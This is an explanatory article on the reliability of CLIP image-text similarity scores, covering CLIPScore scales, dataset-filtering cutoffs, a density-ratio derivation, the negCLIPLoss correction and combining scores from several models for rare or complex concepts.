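# How reliable CLIP similarity scores are for rare or complex concepts

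## What a CLIP score is and what people use it for

CLIP is a model that turns images and texts into vectors (long lists of numbers) so that an image and a text that fits it get similar vectors. OpenAI published the first version in 2021. The name stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training and now also covers models that others have built on the same plan. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented CLIP as a tool for image recognition in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. A user lists some categories in words, and the model picks the one whose vector is closest to the photograph's, without being trained specifically on those categories.

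Other researchers soon began using CLIP's similarity score to measure how well an image and a text match. They use it to evaluate machine-generated captions and images, and builders of large training datasets use it to decide which of several billion images and texts from the web belong together. The score is usually sensible for a snapshot of a dog with the words "a dog on a beach". It is less clear how reliable the score is for an uncommon beetle, a tissue slide or a sentence that makes four statements at once, and these cases are also the most expensive to check by hand.

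### Two encoders and one space

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a single vector, called an embedding. Image and text embeddings lie in one shared space, so a computer can compare them directly. In ViT-B/32, one of the original versions of CLIP, each embedding has 512 numbers.

The comparison uses cosine similarity. For an image embedding v and a text embedding c,

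cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖),

that is, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The CLIP score of an image and a text is this cosine.

CLIP learns through training to give a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" vectors that point in similar directions. For this training, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with their texts from the web. They searched for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries. The queries were every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, some common word pairs, the titles of frequently searched articles and the entries of the dictionary database WordNet. They took at most 20,000 image-text pairs per query. A concept missing from the list could still enter the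 data alongside a more common word, but they didn't search for it specifically.

Training then works on one batch of pairs at a time. Suppose a batch holds three photographs with their captions. The computer works out the cosine of every photograph with every caption and gets a table like this one, with invented numbers of a realistic size:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a bowl of soup" |
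|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | **0.28** | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| photo of the bicycle | 0.14 | **0.30** | 0.13 |
| photo of the soup | 0.11 | 0.16 | **0.27** |

The real pairs sit on the diagonal. For each row, the procedure multiplies the cosines by a scale factor s, and turns them into shares that add up to one:

share of caption j for image i = exp(s · cos_ij) / Σ_k exp(s · cos_ik).

At the initial training scale of about 14, the dog photograph's own caption gets a share of 0.80. The penalty for the row is the negative logarithm of that share, so it shrinks as the share approaches one. The procedure does the same down each column, comparing each caption with all the photographs, and averages the penalties. It then adjusts both encoders slightly to reduce the average, which raises the three diagonal cells and lowers the other six. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so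 each table had over a billion cells.

Training adjusts the scale factor, up to a maximum of 100. At that maximum, the right caption gets a probability above 0.99 if it scores just 0.05 higher than a single rival. Differences of a few hundredths in a CLIP score can therefore matter a great deal.

This training rewards gaps between scores, whatever their overall level, so it doesn't set what cosine a good match should have. Adding 0.10 to all nine cells of the table would leave every share unchanged. The wrong captions in a batch are the captions of other pictures, and most of them are obviously wrong.

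### From cosine to CLIPScore

The step from recognition tool to grade has a standard reference, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, who proposed the cosine as a measure of caption quality. With ViT-B/32 they never met a negative cosine, and their values ran from roughly zero to roughly 0.4. To make the numbers easier to read they stretched them:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0).

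CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5, so a cosine of 0.30 becomes a score of 0.75. This doesn't change the order of positive scores. Hessel and colleagues chose 2.5 for ViT-B/32 only, and warned that a larger model might produce a different spread of cosines. They also recommended starting each caption with "A photo depicts", which slightly improved agreement with people, so a score computed without that prefix is not quite the same measure.

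Later papers use the name "CLIPScore" for values on different scales. *LogicVal* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, uses it for the raw cosine. *Unifying Vision-Language Latents for Zero-label Image Caption Enhancement* (Byun, Guack and colleagues, 2025) lists CLIPScores between 0.25 and 0.28, which also look like raw cosines. *BideDPO* (2025) multiplies the cosine by 100. The same image-text pair can therefore be reported as 0.30, 0.75 or 30, so anyone using a paper's score has to check its scale first.

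### Captions, generated images and web data

Caption researchers use CLIPScore because it needs only the image and the caption being scored. Older metrics compare a machine's caption with captions that people have written for the same picture, so they penalize a good caption that uses unexpected words. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, computed CLIPScore for many captioning systems on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Human captions averaged 0.782, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.31, while short captions from Meta's Llama 3.2 averaged 0.827. The averages alone don't show whether the machine's captions were better or the score favors something in their style.

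For image generators, the text prompt is fixed and the score is supposed to show which picture follows it best. The evidence for this use is weaker. *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) compared CLIPScore with experts' ratings of how well generated pictures matched simplified sentences. The correlation was only 0.17 after correcting for differences in how the experts used the scale. One of the sentences gave a Japanese footballer's name and date of birth, which no picture could confirm. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.42 for images of different cultures, but with human ratings of quality, which the score is not meant to measure. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that scores of this type favor plain pictures over detailed ones that people like better, because the prompt doesn't mention the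 extra detail.

Filtering web datasets is the use of CLIP scores with the largest reach. These datasets take their captions from alt-text, the text a web page attaches to an image, mainly for people who use screen readers. Much of this text is poor. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 10.9% of home-page images with alt-text had uninformative text, such as "blank". The paper also notes that many site owners write alt-text for search engines.

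A CLIP filter computes the cosine for each image-text pair and keeps only the pairs that reach a cutoff. CommonPool, the raw collection behind the DataComp benchmark, has 12.8 billion pairs, too many for people to check by hand. Cutoffs differ between datasets, and the large datasets discard most of the pairs they start with.

Dataset builders say they filter for "alignment" between image and text, but Hong and colleagues object that nobody has defined the term well. A workable definition is that a text is semantically aligned with an image if an informed person would judge that it is true of the image and describes it. A CLIP score is at best an estimate of this alignment.

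### What "reliable" can mean

Someone who calls the score reliable may mean any of three things. The first is that it ranks captions for a single image correctly, so the right caption scores higher than a wrong one. The second is that it ranks different pairs correctly, so a matching pair scores higher than a mismatched pair even when the two share neither image nor text. The third is that one cutoff separates matches from mismatches. Four pairs, again with invented scores, show how some of these claims can hold while others fail.

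| Image | Text | Does it match? | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| motorcycle by a wall | "a motorcycle by a wall" | yes | 0.33 |
| motorcycle by a wall | "a bicycle by a wall" | no | 0.29 |
| brass astrolabe | "a brass astrolabe" | yes | 0.24 |
| brass astrolabe | "a brass trumpet" | no | 0.19 |

Each image scores highest with its correct caption, so the ranking within each image is perfect. But the motorcycle's incorrect bicycle caption scores higher than the astrolabe's correct caption. A filter with a cutoff of 0.28 keeps a mismatched pair, the motorcycle labelled as a bicycle (a false accept), and discards a matching pair, the astrolabe with its correct caption (a false reject). Moving the cutoff can fix either error, but not both.

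A filter needs matching image-text pairs to score higher than mismatched ones across different images, and it needs a cutoff that separates the two groups. Ranking several captions correctly for the same image helps little, because a web image normally comes with only one text. Even if every match in a collection scored above every mismatch, someone would still have to find the cutoff, and it might not work for another collection.

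It is easy to produce wrong captions that still get fairly high CLIP scores. In *FINEMATCH*, Hua, Shi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 replace details in correct captions, removed the results that CLIP scored as poor matches for the image, and had people check and revise the rest. The final captions contained known errors but scored only slightly below the originals. Because they were selected partly by CLIP score, they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are on the web.

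The baseline also shifts with the text. *Query-Time Calibration of CLIP Features for Open-Vocabulary 3D Segmentation* (2026), which uses CLIP to find objects in 3D scenes, applies one cutoff to all queries in a dataset. Before applying it, the method subtracts half the average of each query's 1,000 highest similarities from that query's scores. The correction doesn't change the order of scores within a query, and it would be unnecessary if all queries had the same baseline.

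### The original evidence

Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore mainly on everyday photographs with short, literal captions. Their main claim is about how well it agrees with human ratings, which they measured with Kendall's τ. This statistic is calculated from pairs of items that people rated differently. It is how often the metric puts the two items in the same order as people did, minus how often it reverses them. On the scale they used, 0 means no relation and higher is better. On Flickr8k-Expert, a set of 17,000 expert ratings, CLIPScore reached 51.2, while the best older metric, which used human captions as references, reached 50.1. On a second set, Composite, the figures were 53.8 and 52.4. Because these tests pool ratings of many images, they measure how well CLIPScore ranks image-caption pairs across different images.

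Other tests compared captions for the same image. In Pascal-50S, where people had chosen between two captions, CLIPScore matched the majority's choice 99.3% of the time when one of two human captions was wrong, but only 56.5% of the time when both were correct. In FOIL, where the false caption differs from the true one by a single noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" instead of "bicycle", the true caption scored higher in 87.2% of cases. Hessel and colleagues also collected 250 personal photographs that had never been online, to rule out the possibility that CLIP had memorized the test images. The caption that most raters preferred scored higher in 86% of cases, while agreement among the raters was 93%.

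This is good evidence for ranking, but a later audit suggests that the evidence is narrower than it looks. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correlation over a whole test set is the sum of two abilities, spotting the captions that people gave the lowest mark and ranking the rest. In Flickr8k-Expert, 58% of the samples have the lowest mark. On three newer test sets, CLIPScore beats BLEU-1, a simple count of words shared with human captions, when all samples are included, but does worse than BLEU-1 when the lowest-marked captions are removed.

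This is less damaging than it sounds for a filter, because a filter's job is to spot mismatches. But most of the mismatches in these sets are obvious. On two of the newer sets, Zhang and colleagues could identify nearly all the captions whose only rating was the lowest mark by comparing them with human captions, without looking at the image. They also found that multimodal language models, which take an image as input and can rate a caption directly, now rank first on all three newer sets.

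Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore beyond ordinary photographs. It agreed fairly well with 2,800 ratings of alt-text on Twitter (a τ of 48.4), the test closest to web filtering. On clip-art, it did better than chance but worse than metrics that compare captions with human-written ones. It nearly failed on news pictures, where 95% of captions name a particular person, place or other entity. It agreed with people's choice between two news captions 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 93% for the older metric METEOR. The most common failures involved captions that nobody could verify from the picture alone.

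Their tests included no medical or scientific images, no set built around rare objects, no paragraph-length descriptions and no output from image generators. They also did not test a fixed score cutoff. The captions were in English, and *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) later applied the metric to other languages.

Gambetti and Han (2026), in *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models*, asked 60 people to rate how well long descriptions fitted 25 pictures, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. CLIPScore correlated with the average ratings at 0.90, but its values were far from the ratings themselves. On their fitted line, a score of 0.19 corresponds to a rating of about 0.5, and 0.30 to a rating of 1. People who filter with CLIPScore can correct for this gap by moving the cutoff, unless the gap differs between kinds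 of images and texts. The 25 pairs, all from one dataset, are too few to reveal such differences. They are also too easy, since 20 of them use either the true description or a random one.

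## Setting a cutoff: what the number measures

The best-known cutoffs come from LAION, a group that publishes open datasets of images and texts from the web. For its first large release, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, discarded every pair with a CLIP score below 0.3. They say only that they based this choice on "human inspections". Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, lowered the cutoff to 0.28 for English texts and used 0.26 with a multilingual CLIP for other languages. This step removed about 90% of 50 billion images. OpenAI released larger CLIP models after the work had begun, but the team kept using ViT-B/32 models for consistency.

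Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DATACOMP*, chose a cutoff by experiment. DataComp is a benchmark for filters in which participants select pairs from a fixed pool, CommonPool. A standard recipe then trains a new CLIP model on the selection, and 38 tests measure the model's performance. Gadre and colleagues tried cutoffs from very lenient to very strict and got the best models from roughly the top-scoring 30% of pairs. That share corresponds to a cutoff of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with ViT-L/14, a larger OpenAI model. With the ViT-L/14 cutoff, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, rose from 72.3% without filtering to 76.4%.

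Smaller projects have used much lower cutoffs. *VLURes* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of about 1,000 image-text pairs each in English, Japanese, Swahili and Urdu, where each text is a full article. It used CLIP scores to pick the most relevant image for each article, with a cutoff of 0.15. SD-MAR also uses 0.15, which removed 6 of 2,074 pairs (0.3%) in one of its domains. We can't tell from that count alone whether nearly all the pairs were good or the cutoff was too low to catch the bad ones. SafeAtlas-VL uses 0.3, like LAION-400M, but applies it to a relevance score, so the two cutoffs are comparable only if the scores are on the same scale.

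### One cutoff, different models and data

Gadre and colleagues report the share of CommonPool that each cutoff keeps. Both columns cover the same pairs and differ only in the scoring model.

| Share of pool kept | Cutoff with ViT-B/32 | Cutoff with ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.295 |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.266 |
| 30% | 0.281 | 0.243 |
| 50% | 0.247 | 0.203 |
| 75% | 0.215 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 0.193 | 0.129 |

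A cutoff of 0.300 keeps 20% of the pool with ViT-B/32 and less than 10% with ViT-L/14. Switching to the larger model without changing the cutoff would therefore unintentionally cut the number of pairs kept by more than half. With ViT-B/32, lowering the cutoff slightly, from 0.300 to 0.281, keeps 50% more pairs. A cutoff of 0.15 would remove less than 10% of this raw web data with ViT-B/32 and between 10% and 25% with ViT-L/14.

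Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't convert one model's cutoffs into the other's, because the difference between the columns grows from 0.030 at the strict end to 0.064 at the lenient end. The cutoffs also depend on where the pairs come from. Gadre and colleagues computed average scores for four existing collections and trained a small CLIP model on 5 million random pairs from each to see how useful the data was.

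| Collection | Average score, ViT-B/32 | Average score, ViT-L/14 | ImageNet accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC12M (filtered alt-text) | 0.306 | 0.268 | 27.8% |
| YFCC15M (Flickr photos) | 0.262 | 0.198 | 22.6% |
| RedCaps (Reddit posts) | 0.281 | 0.240 | 26.8% |
| Shutterstock (stock photos) | 0.314 | 0.273 | 21.0% |

The average Flickr pair would fail LAION's English cutoff, and the average Shutterstock pair would pass it easily. Much of this difference probably arises because a stock-photo site needs descriptions that buyers can search, while someone uploading holiday pictures may write about the holiday. A single cutoff across a mixed collection would therefore remove far more pairs from some sources than from others. A higher average score doesn't necessarily mean higher quality, since Shutterstock has the highest scores and the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the four sources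 (last column).

Even DataComp's 30% cutoff depends on the amount of training. When Gadre and colleagues trained ten times longer on a pool of 128 million pairs, the average over the 38 tests was 43.0% for the top 30% of pairs by ViT-B/32 score, 44.2% for the top 40% and 43.3% for the top half. These small differences suggest that a longer training run can use a looser filter. The DataComp cutoffs are therefore good starting points for training a CLIP model on similar data with a similar budget, but Gadre and colleagues did not choose them to separate correct captions from incorrect ones.

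Ranking the pairs by score and keeping a fixed share avoids reusing one model's cutoff on another. *InfCLIP* (2026), a method for selecting training data, includes this as a baseline and calls the CLIP score "a widely used proxy for cleanness". But a fixed share doesn't account for how clean the collection already is. If 950 of 1,000 pairs match and a filter keeps the top 300, it discards at least 650 matching pairs.

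### What an ideally trained score estimates

CLIP's training determines what the differences between scores should mean, but it doesn't fix their overall level. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) derives the meaning of these differences from the training task.

Take one image i and a batch of texts. One of the texts belongs to the image. The others belong to other images, so for this image they are random draws from all the texts in the training data. Let p(t) be the probability of text t in the data as a whole, and p(t | i) its probability as the text of image i. Their ratio is

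r(i, t) = p(t | i) / p(t).

A ratio of 50 means that the text is 50 times as likely with this image as with an image picked at random, and a ratio of 1 means that the image makes no difference. By Bayes' rule, the probability that text j is the one that belongs to the image is

r(i, t_j) / Σ_k r(i, t_k).

Training compares this with the share that the model computes from its cosines, which has exp(s · cos) in place of r, with s as the scale factor. The average penalty is lowest when the computed shares equal the true probabilities. For an ideal model this requires

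exp(s · cos(i, t)) = Z(i) · r(i, t).

The factor Z(i) may differ from image to image, because it cancels when the model compares texts for one image. But training also runs in the other direction and compares images for one text. The same argument then gives a factor that may depend only on the text. The ratio r is the same in both directions, since p(t | i) / p(t) and p(i | t) / p(i) both equal p(i, t) / (p(i) p(t)). So the image's factor has to equal the text's factor for every combination of image and text, which is possible only if both are one constant, Z. Taking logarithms gives

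cos(i, t) = (ln r(i, t) + ln Z) / s.

An ideal CLIP score is the pointwise mutual information of the image and text, plus a constant, all divided by the scale factor. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. Training doesn't determine the constant, so a cutoff of 0.28 has no meaning until someone finds the score that a particular model gives to pairs that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts.

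Real models only approximate this. The supplement to *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* describes a test with known true ratios, using 8 or 16 artificial labels as "captions" and points scattered around a center for each label as "images". Small networks trained with CLIP's method estimated the ratios well enough to explain over 99% of their variation in every setting. This confirms the derivation for a small set of captions, but it is little evidence about a web vocabulary in which many names occur only a few times.

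### Correct captions that should score low

When the score is used as a test of correctness, it matters that the formula gives a correct caption a higher ratio if it fits fewer images. Suppose a caption fits 1 image in 50 and is equally likely to be written for each of those images. It is then 50 times as likely with a fitting image as with a random one, so its ratio is 50. The caption's overall popularity cancels in the ratio. Under the same assumption, a caption that fits 1 image in 20,000 has a ratio of 20,000.

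The table shows this calculation for four captions, all correct for the same photograph of an otterhound. The scale factor is 100, the value for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14. The frequencies and the constant are invented; the constant makes a ratio of 1 correspond to a score of 0.20.

| Caption | Images it fits | ln r | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an image" | all | 0 | 0.200 |
| "a dog" | 1 in 50 | 3.9 | 0.239 |
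| "a hound" | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.269 |
| "an otterhound" | 1 in 20,000 | 9.9 | 0.299 |

The rare name, "an otterhound", should get the highest score of the four captions, 0.06 above "a dog". That difference is larger than the gap between the cutoffs that keep 10% and 30% of CommonPool. A cutoff of 0.28 would keep only "an otterhound" and discard the other three captions, though they are also correct. Even a model that has learned its task perfectly therefore gives a low score to a well-matched caption made of common words.

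How high would the cutoff have to be if the aim were only to remove mismatches? Suppose that a share π of a pool consists of genuine pairs and that the rest are images with randomly assigned texts. The probability that a pair with ratio r is genuine is then

π r / (π r + 1 − π).

If only a tenth of the pairs in the pool are genuine, a photograph captioned "a dog" with a ratio of 50 still has an 85% chance of being genuine. The break-even point is then a ratio of 9, or a score of 0.222 in the example. If half of the pairs are genuine, the break-even point falls to a ratio of 1, or a score of 0.200. Raising the cutoff from 0.200 to 0.28 would mainly remove vague captions.

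This calculation makes lenient cutoffs look better than they are, because mismatches on the web are often far from random. A shop may show one shoe under the name of another, and that pair can have a high ratio. Specific captions may also be better for training, since a new model learns less from "a dog" than from "an otterhound". This could be part of why DataComp's best filters are so strict. Gadre and colleagues print ten randomly chosen captions that passed their 30% filter, and most name a particular product, such as "Porsche Cayman S" or "Tripod Delphin TPX3 Silver". The sample is tiny, and one caption, "Mett.jpg auf www.funpot.net", is a file name and a website, but the sample fits the idea that the filter favors specific texts.

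The ratio also depends on what people write, whether or not it is true. If many web pages call cheetahs leopards, the caption "a leopard" has a high ratio for a photograph of a cheetah, so an ideal model would give the pair a high score. Better training on the same data wouldn't remove this error.

The derivation implies that an ideal model would give the correct name of a rare concept a high score, so a low score means that the real model has estimated the ratio badly. This can happen because learning a rare concept lowers the average training penalty very little. Suppose again that 1 image in 50 shows a dog, and that 1 text in 20,000 is the name of a particular rare breed, always with the right picture. A training batch of 32,768 pairs then contains about 655 dogs. If the model treats the breed's name as another word for "dog", it gives all 655 pictures the same score for that caption,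 and its penalty is about ln 655, or 6.5. If it has learned the breed, only two or three pictures are still candidates, and the penalty is about 1. Averaged over all captions, the improvement is less than 0.0003, which can easily get lost among everything else the model has to learn.

### Vague texts that score too high

Real models also get vague texts wrong, in the opposite direction. Under the formula, a text that fits every image equally well should score low with all of them. Uchiyama and colleagues found that CLIP learns to score such texts about equally with every image, but not to score them low. They used CLIP to estimate how much each COCO caption changes the probabilities of different images, then ranked the captions by the result, which is near zero when a caption scores about the same with every image. The lowest-ranked captions were notes from annotators whose picture hadn't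 loaded, such as "There is no image to be reviewed on this hit", with a value of 1.6. A caption about a waitress showing off a pizza in front of a mural of Venice reached 38.6.

A vague text can pass a CLIP score cutoff without fitting its picture, while a specific and correct pair falls below it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that texts containing words like "image" or "photo" get fairly high scores with any picture. Very plain pictures have a similar advantage. For example, a picture of an adapter ring scores well with "white", "empty" and "circle". In the derivation, the factor Z should be constant, but in practice it is larger for some texts and images than for others.

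Wang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting how well the image and the text match everything else. The corrected score is known as negCLIPLoss. (Their paper uses the same quantity with the opposite sign and calls it s-CLIPLoss, so there lower values are better.) For pair i in a batch,

negCLIPLoss_i = cos_ii − R_i,

R_i = (1 / 2s) · [ ln Σ_j exp(s · cos_ij) + ln Σ_j exp(s · cos_ji) ].

The first sum runs over all texts in the batch for image i, and the second over all images for text i. The exponentials make the highest cosines dominate each sum. Here is a batch of three pairs with invented scores and a scale factor of 100.

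| | "sheep above a harbor" | "image 3" | "American football match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the harbor | **0.27** | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| photo of a metal ring | 0.10 | **0.28** | 0.11 |
| photo of the match | 0.13 | 0.29 | **0.33** |

By CLIP score alone, the metal ring captioned "image 3" scores higher than the harbor with its correct caption, so a cutoff of 0.275 would keep the ring and drop the harbor. For the ring, the sum over texts has only one large term and gives 0.280 after taking the logarithm and dividing by 100. The sum over images gives 0.293 because "image 3" scores even higher with the football photo. R is the average of the two, about 0.287, so negCLIPLoss is 0.280 − 0.287 = −0.007. The harbor's own cosine dominates both of its sums, so R is 0.270 and negCLIPLoss is practically zero. The football match's negCLIPLoss is practically zero for the same reason, so the ring now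 ranks last.

Wang and colleagues use batches of 32,768 pairs, drawn at random from the pool they want to filter, and average over ten batches. In batches this large, weak matches add up too. In one of the two sums, 32,767 rivals at a cosine of 0.15 count as much as a single rival at 0.254. The extra computation is small because CLIP filtering already requires the embeddings.

We can also read the correction as a repair of the ideal formula. Dividing exp(s · cos) by its average over many texts gives one estimate of the ratio r, and dividing it by its average over many images gives another. Apart from a constant, negCLIPLoss is the mean of the logarithms of these two estimates, divided by s. If a model's Z were constant, the two estimates would agree and the subtraction would change very little.

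Wang and colleagues tested the method on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, of which they could still download about 110 million. They used each score to select the same number of pairs, then trained the same model on each selection.

| Scoring model and share kept | ImageNet: CLIP score → negCLIPLoss | Average of 38 tests: CLIP score → negCLIPLoss |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, 30% | 26.4% → 27.9% | 32.2% → 32.9% |
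| ViT-L/14, 20% | 25.4% → 27.4% | 31.0% → 32.5% |
| ViT-B/32, 30% | 27.6% → 28.8% | 33.2% → 33.6% |
| ViT-B/32, 20% | 27.0% → 28.9% | 32.2% → 33.0% |

The gains are consistent but modest. The ImageNet figure was 17.3% without any filter, so the ordinary CLIP score already provides most of the benefit. The larger improvements in the paper's abstract, 5.3 points on ImageNet and 2.8 on average, come from combining negCLIPLoss with a second method that selects images resembling the training images of the test tasks.

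The average gain also depends on the settings. Wang and colleagues tried eight combinations of scale factor and batch size with ViT-B/32 and 30% of the pairs. Only the combination they recommend, a scale factor of 100 with batches of 32,768, beat the plain CLIP score's average of 33.2%. Six others averaged between 32.6% and 33.1%, and one with a scale factor of 1,000 averaged 24.4%. The ImageNet result improved in seven of the eight. All these figures measure the performance of the model trained on the selected data. The direct evidence that negCLIPLoss is better at recognizing good pairs is a few illustrated examples.

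negCLIPLoss does not protect correct but generic captions. It removes the undeserved bonus of texts like "image 3", but it also lowers the score of "a dog" because that caption fits many other pictures in the batch. For rare names, the effect depends on the model's error. If the model gives an unfamiliar name low scores with every picture, the text's part of R is also low, and the correct pair moves up. If it treats the name as a synonym for "dog", the name matches hundreds of other dogs in the batch, and the corrected score is about as low as that of the generic caption.

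## Choosing the scoring model

A correction like negCLIPLoss works with whatever embeddings the scoring model produces. Changing the model changes the embeddings, and with them the order of the pairs. The most detailed study of this is *Mixture-of-Scores*, which Wu, Tan and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. They could still download about 2.8 million of the 3.3 million alt-text pairs in the CC3M collection. They scored each pair with 18 models from four families: six of OpenAI's CLIP models, five from EVA-CLIP (a later project with improved training), and seven BLIP and BLIP2 models, which also learn to write captions and to decide whether a text matches an image. All 18 scores are cosine similarities.

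### How far the scores differ

For each pair, Wu and colleagues computed the standard deviation of its scores across the models. It averaged about 0.15 and reached 0.29, out of a possible 0.5. They also used each model's scores to rank every pair in the collection from 1 to 100. The standard deviation of a pair's ranks ranged from 4 to 46. The maximum is about 50, which would occur if half the models ranked a pair at the very top and the other half at the very bottom, so for some pairs the models' rankings differ almost as much as possible.

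Filters built on these scores therefore discard different pairs. When each filter removed the same share of the collection, Wu and colleagues found almost no pairs that all 18 models discarded, even with half of the data removed. This measure is strict, because the overlap would be zero if 17 models discarded exactly the same pairs and the eighteenth discarded the others. Someone choosing between two models would learn more from the overlap between those two.

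Differences in scale between the models may inflate the spread of their scores. *Mixture-of-Scores* defines the score as a plain cosine, but the limit of 0.5 applies to scores between 0 and 1. The proof in the *Supplementary Material of Mixture-of-Scores* assumes scores normalized to that range but doesn't explain how to normalize them. With raw cosines, some of the spread would not reflect disagreement. For example, a pair exactly at the 50% cutoff of both ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 in DataComp's pool has the same rank with both models, but its two scores have a standard deviation of 0.022. Rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't fully solve this, since a single extreme pair can shift all the others. Ranks don't depend on scale, so they are better evidence that the models order the pairs differently.

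### Rare categories and crowded scenes

Wu and colleagues then looked at which pairs have the most widely spread scores. They used one program to list the objects in each image and another to extract the objects named in its text, then averaged the spread over all pairs containing each object. The 20 objects with the lowest spread were mostly common ones, while the 20 with the highest spread tended to be rarer. Scenes with more objects also had a larger spread. To compare scenes, they added the number of object categories in each image to the number of individual objects and sorted the images into 50 groups by the total, which measures how crowded the image is but not how complicated its caption is.

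Both results are what one would expect if models learn rare concepts unevenly, depending on which web pages were in their training data. But the evidence is weaker for rare categories than for crowded scenes, because it comes from the two ends of a list and not from a measured relation with frequency. The spread was also largest for pairs of medium quality and smaller for very good and very bad ones, so rare objects may show more spread because more of their pairs are of medium quality. Wu and colleagues didn't check for this by comparing rare and common objects at the same average score. They also measured the spread here in scores, not ranks, although a constant difference in scale between models would raise the spread for common and rare objects alike.

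A large spread between models shows that at least one has scored a pair wrongly, but not which one. Suppose that one model ranks a photograph captioned "an otterhound" in the top tenth of a collection and another ranks it in the bottom third. The first model may have learned the breed while the second hasn't. Or the dog may be a bloodhound, and the first model gives a high score to any photograph of a large hound captioned with the name of a hound breed. Both cases can produce the same ranks. Models can also agree and be wrong, because those that learned from similar web pages can share errors. The spread is more useful for deciding which pairs a person should check.

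### Combining several scores

Wu and colleagues propose to combine the scores into a weighted average in which outliers count for less. For a pair with M scores S_1 to S_M, the first step is to compute how close each score is to the others. They call this the density:

d_k = −(1 / (M − 1)) · Σ_{j≠k} |S_k − S_j|.

The density is the average distance to the other scores with a minus sign, so a score close to the rest has a higher density. The second step turns the densities into weights that add up to one:

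w_k = exp(d_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(d_j / τ).

Each pair's temperature τ controls how much its weights differ. It increases linearly with the pair's spread, from 0.5 at the smallest spread in the collection to 1.5 at the largest, so the weights are more even when the models disagree. The final score is Σ w_k S_k.

Here is an example with four invented scores, in a collection where the spread runs from 0.01 to 0.29.

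| Score | Density | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.256 |
| 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.265 |
| 0.61 | −0.16 | 0.265 |
| 0.25 | −0.40 | 0.213 |

The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.176, which gives a temperature of about 1.09. The outlier's weight falls from 0.25 in a plain average to 0.213, which raises the combined score from 0.550 to 0.564. The formula is the version to use, because the code printed in the paper leaves out the minus sign, which gives the outlier the largest weight and lowers the combined score to 0.534.

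To test the method, Wu and colleagues filtered CC3M with each score and trained a CLIP model on what was left. Filtering with the mixture of all 18 scores raised ImageNet accuracy from 13.9% to 15.6%. The single score they list as best, a BLIP score chosen for its average over eight tests, reached 14.3%. On each test, the mixture beat the best single score for that test by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points. The mixture also did best on every test with 100 million pairs from LAION-400M, where using it to remove 10% of the data raised ImageNet accuracy from 61.1% to 64.1%, compared with 63.5% for the best single score. On 100 pairs that people had rated for alignment, the mixture agreed with the ratings better than the other scores did.

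It is less clear that the weighting explains these gains. Wu and colleagues report that a plain average of the 18 scores did 1.1 to 2.4 points worse than the mixture on the five tests where they compared the two. But the weights are nearly equal in the example, as they typically are with this method, because the temperature is low only when the scores are close together. A plain average should then select almost the same pairs, so a gap of this size is surprising.

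Other studies have had mixed results with combined scores. In *Filter Like You Test*, Shechter and Carmon (2025) combined 12 scores to filter the 119 million pairs they could download from DataComp's pool of 128 million. Adding up the raw scores gave a model with 32.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Rescaling each score first to have the same average and spread raised this to 34.4%, because the scores with the widest range no longer dominated the sum, but the best single score already gave 34.2%. They reached 35.9% by learning how much weight to give each score, so that a model trained on the weighted data would do better on ImageNet's training images. This method requires labelled examples of what the final model should be good at.

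Methods that favor the majority can fail on rare concepts. If the score of 0.25 in the example comes from the only model that can tell an otterhound from a bloodhound, and the caption is wrong, the mixture moves the result in the wrong direction. The shift is small with these weights, but a method that discounted outliers more heavily would increase the error. The benchmarks in these studies mostly measure ordinary recognition and retrieval, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

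### Accuracy and value as a filter

The results of Wu and colleagues on CC3M don't support simply picking the largest or most accurate model available. The table shows how well a model trained on the filtered data recognized ImageNet images and how often it found the right caption for a photograph in Flickr30K, a collection of everyday pictures. Within each family, the models are in order of size. The BLIP and BLIP2 rows are for versions without fine-tuning.

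| Scoring model | ImageNet | Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 13.9% | 19.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.0% | 22.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 14.0% | 22.9% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 14.6% | 22.2% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 14.7% | 22.4% |
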